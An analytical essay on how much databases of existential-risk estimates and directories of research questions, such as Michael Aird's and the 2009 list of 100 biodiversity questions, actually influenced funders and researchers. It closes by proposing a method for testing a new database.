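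This result is surprising because the superforecasters were much less worried about AI than Ord was. But their estimate of pandemic risk is about 300 times lower than his, partly because they were forecasting extinction and he was estimating every kind of existential catastrophe.

Aird's spreadsheet helps with the probability of each risk but has little on the fraction of it that an intervention would remove, which is usually harder to estimate. A curator who wants to influence funders might do more good by collecting estimates of that fraction. It is possible to get them, since experts and superforecasters in the 2024 nuclear study estimated how far six policies would cut the risk.

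The decision to spend anything at all also has a threshold. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* converts the tournament's forecasts into expected deaths and puts a money value on preventing them. It concludes that even quite low forecasts justify high spending if there are cost-effective ways to reduce the risk.

Suppose a programme costs $100 million and removes one ten-thousandth of the total extinction risk. If that risk is 1%, as the superforecasters thought, the programme prevents about 8,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people, at a cost of $12,500 per death prevented. At a risk of 0.1% the cost rises to $125,000, and at 0.01% to $1.25 million. A government willing to pay $1 million per life would fund the programme in the first two cases, so learning that the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% would not change its decision.

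A database may be worth keeping even if it rarely changes a decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder with $1 million to give has a 2% chance of switching causes after reading it, and that switching makes the grant 50% more valuable. The expected gain is $10,000 (0.02 × 0.5 × $1 million), which is probably more than a year's upkeep costs. With ten such funders, there is an 82% chance that none switches. A curator could therefore run a worthwhile database for years without hearing of a changed decision.

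### What readers did with the estimates

In December 2021 Aird, posting as MichaelA, reviewed his estimates database on the forum. He considered it one of his most useful posts. He often recommended it and often saw other people cite or recommend it, but he didn't name any decision it had changed.

The clearest account from a reader comes from Risto Uuk, who found a couple of new sources there for his project at the Estonian parliament's Foresight Centre. He planned to cover possible scenarios, probabilities and the EU's role for AI, engineered pandemics and climate change. Aird asked why the list was so short, since he thought several other risks, including nuclear weapons, were roughly on a par with climate change. Uuk replied that he would add a section on other risks if he had space, and that he had put climate change first because the EU arguably had a bigger role in it than in nuclear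 risk.

Uuk was judging the fraction, not the probability. Ord puts climate change and nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 each, so his estimates couldn't have settled the choice. The database seems to have improved the project's sources without changing its main topics.

Later writers have also relied directly on the best-known sources. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) has a table of views on AI risk that includes Ord's figures, a survey of 738 AI experts and an open letter. It describes Ord's figures as chances of human extinction, although he was estimating existential catastrophe. Checking the database could have prevented this mistake. Aird had predicted that people would rely on Ord's numbers for years.

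*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) illustrates a different reason to use a source other than Aird's spreadsheet. Its model needs a yearly figure for the extra deaths that dangerous technology might cause, which the author derives from the tournament's forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and of biological catastrophes that kill 1%, 10% or 100% of humanity. It helps that the same people answered a set of related questions, because Aird's spreadsheet mostly has single answers from people who were each asked something slightly different.

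The database may have encouraged people to make new estimates. In September 2020 a commenter called amandango charted the 2008 survey's results and wrote that the spreadsheet had made them want forecasts that were easier to compare. Less than three weeks later, Aird linked to a lively LessWrong thread where people were forecasting existential risk up to 2120. He didn't say whether the database had influenced the thread.

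Copies of the data are easier to trace than changes in what people work on. *xrisk questions*, the forecast search engine's data file, reproduces many of the database's rows, and AI Impacts drew on them for its own list. CSER includes the database among its research tools, partly to encourage newcomers to improve on the estimates. These examples show that people found the database useful enough to pass on, but they are weaker evidence of influence than a grant or career decision that changed because of it.

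### What readers did with the lists of questions

The question directory had 163 forum votes in a saved copy, compared with 130 for the estimates database, but Aird was much less pleased with the directory. In his review, posted as MichaelA, he wrote that people had used it less than he would have guessed. He still knew of nobody who had definitely picked a project from the directory and finished it, which he found "kinda surprising and sad".

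Aird knew of two later lists that the directory had substantially influenced: the 80,000 Hours article that arranges questions by discipline, and a set of humanities topics that a researcher known as Lizka wrote for Rethink Priorities. He thought both were good but saw no clear sign that either had led to research.

He may have missed some successes. The directory had no form for reporting a project and linked to other people's pages, so a student who found a topic through it would probably credit the page that listed the question.

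About six weeks after the review, Peter Slattery commented that the directory was very practical, that he returned to it when deciding what to research next, and that he recommended it to others. He thought it might have helped bring about "a lot of good outcomes" but didn't name any. The directory may have contributed to MIT's AI Risk Repository, which he later led, but his comment is too general to show this.

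Edo Arad's experience is more discouraging because poor record-keeping is less likely to explain it. Arad had published a list of research projects for newcomers in 2019, and wrote in the comments on MichaelA's directory that nobody had yet got in touch to take one on. Arad had also gone through the list in person with people who said they wanted to do research with the Israeli effective altruism group, with very little success. They already had someone to explain the questions, so a better layout probably wouldn't have helped much.

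Arad's explanation was that even a small contribution to research is slow and intimidating, and that it is hard to work alone on somebody else's problem. People have their own interests and no particular reason to devote themselves to "subquestion 3.5.1". Recognition, new skills and company might make up for this. Arad suggested taking one small problem, finding an organisation that wanted the answer, and forming a team from local groups, perhaps with a prize. But a local group that Arad had tried to start, on questions about feeding people after a disaster, hadn't succeeded either.

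Nuño Sempere, who works on forecasting, had similar trouble. In *Negative thoughts on a proposal for a database of project ideas* (2021), posted as NegativeNuno, he told someone planning such a database that it had about a 70% chance of failing, though he called this a made-up number based on less than 15 minutes of thought. Better evidence came from his own attempt, for which he had recruited about ten volunteers before collecting projects and estimating their impact. This should have ensured some demand, but all but one dropped out. The last was probably going to write her master's thesis on the project he had given her, but a later note says she dropped out too.

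Sempere's projects were small tasks, so his result may not fully apply to databases of research questions. He also admitted that he hadn't tried launching a central list with a lot of publicity, which might be enough to establish one. Even so, he expected people to spend fewer hours on projects from the proposed database than its creator would spend building it.

Other groups tried to match volunteers with projects instead of only listing ideas. An early one, .impact, reported in *What has .impact done so far?* that it had fewer volunteers than expected and that software projects took them much longer. Impact CoLabs later built a website where project leaders could advertise for help and volunteers could search by cause and skill. Its team closed the site in 2022 because they doubted that a volunteer-run site could attract as many projects and volunteers as they had calculated it would need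 to keep growing. They had also struggled to vet projects and manage volunteers. The volunteers became less motivated when another organisation considered building something similar, although it decided not to.

David Reinstein of The Unjournal then started a table of "quick wins", mostly tasks that one person could finish in under a week. Joe Rogero took it over and added forms for new ideas and for volunteers. One commenter urged him to record whether anyone did a project, because people often start lists that they expect somebody else to find useful. Rogero said he wouldn't regret the work even if the table failed, since he would use it himself.

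### Mentors instead of a database

Aird had planned something more ambitious than the directory. In May 2021, *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (MichaelA, 2021) described an apparent puzzle: effective altruism had people who wanted to do research, important questions and willing funders, but these came together less often than they could. Another post in the series, *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?*, cites the directory as evidence that there was no shortage of questions.

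In *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline*, Aird ranked 19 possible remedies. He put "a central, editable database to help people choose and do research projects" seventh. Buck Shlegeris, who helped to run a fund for effective altruism projects, went through the whole list in reply:

| Aird's rank | Remedy | Shlegeris's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More or better research organisations | In favour |
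| 2 | Research training programmes | In favour, but mentors are scarce |
| 3 | More capacity to assess grants | Good, but not the main obstacle |
| 4 | Thesis advice, such as Effective Thesis | Not excited about it for longtermist research |
| 5 | Training outside effective altruism | No view yet |
| 6 | Research by people outside the movement | Hard to bring about |
| 7 | Editable project database | Pessimistic |
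| 10 | More mentoring and feedback, including from peers | Contact with senior researchers helps more |

The ranking is rough, since Aird ordered the remedies by how important, neglected and workable they seemed, without collecting systematic data, and warned that each could take many forms. He didn't explain why the database came seventh. Most of the options above it would provide jobs, training or money, while a database mainly helps people who already have the time and skill to use it. He still liked the idea of a database enough to consider donating to someone who would build one.

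Shlegeris thought that research without a mentor was the bigger problem, and that a database was mostly useful to people with very little supervision. By his figures, he could assess a grant in about two hours, so five hours a week would be enough to fund 40 people for four months at a time. He also suggested that mentors spend an hour or two a week with each person. Mentoring 40 people would therefore take experienced researchers 40–80 hours a week, 8 to 16 times as long as assessing their grants.

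Aird answered that the database was partly meant to help people find mentors. That would help if willing mentors were hard to find, but not if those mentors were already busy. Shlegeris seems right about difficult longtermist questions, where a beginner needs a lot of background before they can contribute. A database could do more for specialists, such as virologists, who may not need a mentor because they already know how to do research and just want to know which question matters.

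By December 2021 Aird had dropped the idea and was concentrating on mentoring through training programmes, expanding research organisations, and sharing advice on research and management. He offered to explain the change but never seems to have published his full reasons. It was consistent, though, with his ranking, which put organisations and training programmes in the top two places. He already worked at Rethink Priorities, partly because he thought it could expand well, and had spent a lot of time on its first internship programme.

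### The 100 biodiversity questions ten years later

The best data on what happens after a list of research questions is published come from conservation. Sutherland's workshop method produced 100 questions about global biodiversity, published in 2009. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) examined how much attention each had received.

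By July 2016, 229 papers had cited the list:

| Reason for citing it | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General statement that biodiversity matters | 104 | 45% |
| Justifying research on a listed question or theme | 70 | 31% |
| Compiling another list of questions | 32 | 14% |
| Pointing out a missing topic | 5 | 2% |
| Other reasons | 18 | 8% |

The 70 papers are far more than anyone has found for Aird's directory. But a citation alone doesn't show that a list influenced the choice of topic, because a researcher can choose the topic first and then look for a respectable list to cite.

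Jucker and colleagues then compared each question's relevance with the research effort it had received. To measure relevance, they asked 222 people, mostly from Europe and the US, to each rate ten randomly chosen questions on a scale of 1 to 10, or about 22 ratings per question. To measure effort, they searched Scopus for review papers published since 2009 and read up to 100 titles and abstracts for each question. They classified 2,142 of the 6,934 papers they assessed as pertinent, and estimated that the average question had 53 reviews.

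More relevant questions had received more effort, but the correlation was only 0.29, so relevance accounts for about 8% of the variation in effort (0.29² ≈ 0.08). The team also found 21 gaps, meaning questions in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort. About 25 would be expected by chance if the two scores were unrelated. One neglected area was freshwater ecosystems, which respondents rated among the most relevant themes. Over five years, there had been 72% more publications on conserving marine biodiversity than on conserving freshwater biodiversity.

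None of this shows whether the list changed what people studied. The team didn't compare the listed questions with similar ones that were left off, so they couldn't tell whether the listed ones did better. They also didn't compare the number of reviews before and after 2009. Interest in some topics, such as climate change, would probably have grown without the list.

Jucker and colleagues point out that even the weak correlation has two possible explanations. Researchers may be working hardest on the most pressing problems, or they may consider a problem pressing because they have heard so much about it. People rated questions as more relevant when they knew the topic well, and they are more likely to know a topic that many others have studied.

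A better study would compare questions that narrowly made a list with questions that narrowly missed it. The 2019 UK biosecurity exercise would suit this, because in its final session the group moved 11 questions onto the list of 80 and 11 off it. Someone could count the papers on each of those 22 questions before and after the list came out in 2021. If research grew faster on the promoted questions than on the dropped ones, the list probably had an effect, though with so few questions only a large difference would be convincing.

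### A test for a new project

Sempere's comparison is a good starting point for anyone planning a question database. It is the ratio of the hours people spend on projects they found in the database to the hours spent running it. If the ratio is below 1, the database has taken more work than it has produced.

The weakness of this ratio is that people might have done equally good work anyway. Aaron Gertler, whom Aird consulted about the directory, said that anyone seeking a grant for a fuller list should first show that at least a few people would use it who would otherwise have picked worse topics. The hours can be adjusted to reflect this:

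adjusted ratio = sum of (hours on each finished project × share of its value that is new) ÷ hours put in

The share of a project's value attributable to a database depends on what the person would have done without it. The share is 100% if they would have done nothing useful, 10% if they are a student who would have written a thesis 90% as valuable, and zero if they would have done the same project anyway.

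The numbers in this example are invented. The curator spends 120 hours building a database and 30 hours maintaining it over a year, and mentors spend 50 hours helping its users, for a total of 200 hours.

| Users | Hours worked | What would have happened anyway | Share that is new | Hours credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thesis students | 800 | Theses 90% as valuable | 10% | 80 |
| One new researcher | 100 | No research | 100% | 100 |
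| One experienced researcher | 150 | The same project | 0% | 0 |
| Five volunteers who dropped out | 100 | No research | Nothing finished | 0 |
| Total | 1,150 | | | 180 |

Sempere's ratio is 5.75 before adjustment but only 0.9 after it. The adjusted ratio depends heavily on the value of the theses the two students would otherwise have written. If those would have been 80% as valuable, the credited hours rise to 260 and the ratio to 1.3. The ratio also depends on how the mentors' time is valued. If an hour of it is worth three of anyone else's, the time counted against the database rises to 300 hours, and the ratio falls below 1 even with 260 credited hours.

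When people choose a project, a curator should ask what they would otherwise work on, because after months of work they may find it hard to imagine having done anything else. The curator can write again six months later to find out who finished. Hours saved by avoiding duplicate work also count as a benefit, but sometimes only in part, because duplicate work may be useful. At least four effective altruism organisations have studied salt and high blood pressure and reached fairly similar conclusions. A researcher at one of them argued that this agreement is useful because each organisation used its own methods.

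A curator can run the test before building much. Sempere recommended finding an existing group that will firmly commit to a set number of hours, then making a short list of projects for that group. Ten questions in a spreadsheet might take a day to prepare. The curator could also show each visitor the questions in a random order and see whether people choose the ones near the top more often. That would show whether the list influences which question people pick, but not whether they would have done any research without it.

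Counting hours doesn't work for a database of estimates, because a reader may make a better decision in five minutes. Its curator could instead ask funders to write down, before and after reading the estimates, how they would divide their money. The curator should also ask anyone who moves a grant from one cause to another which estimate changed their mind, to learn which entries to check most carefully.
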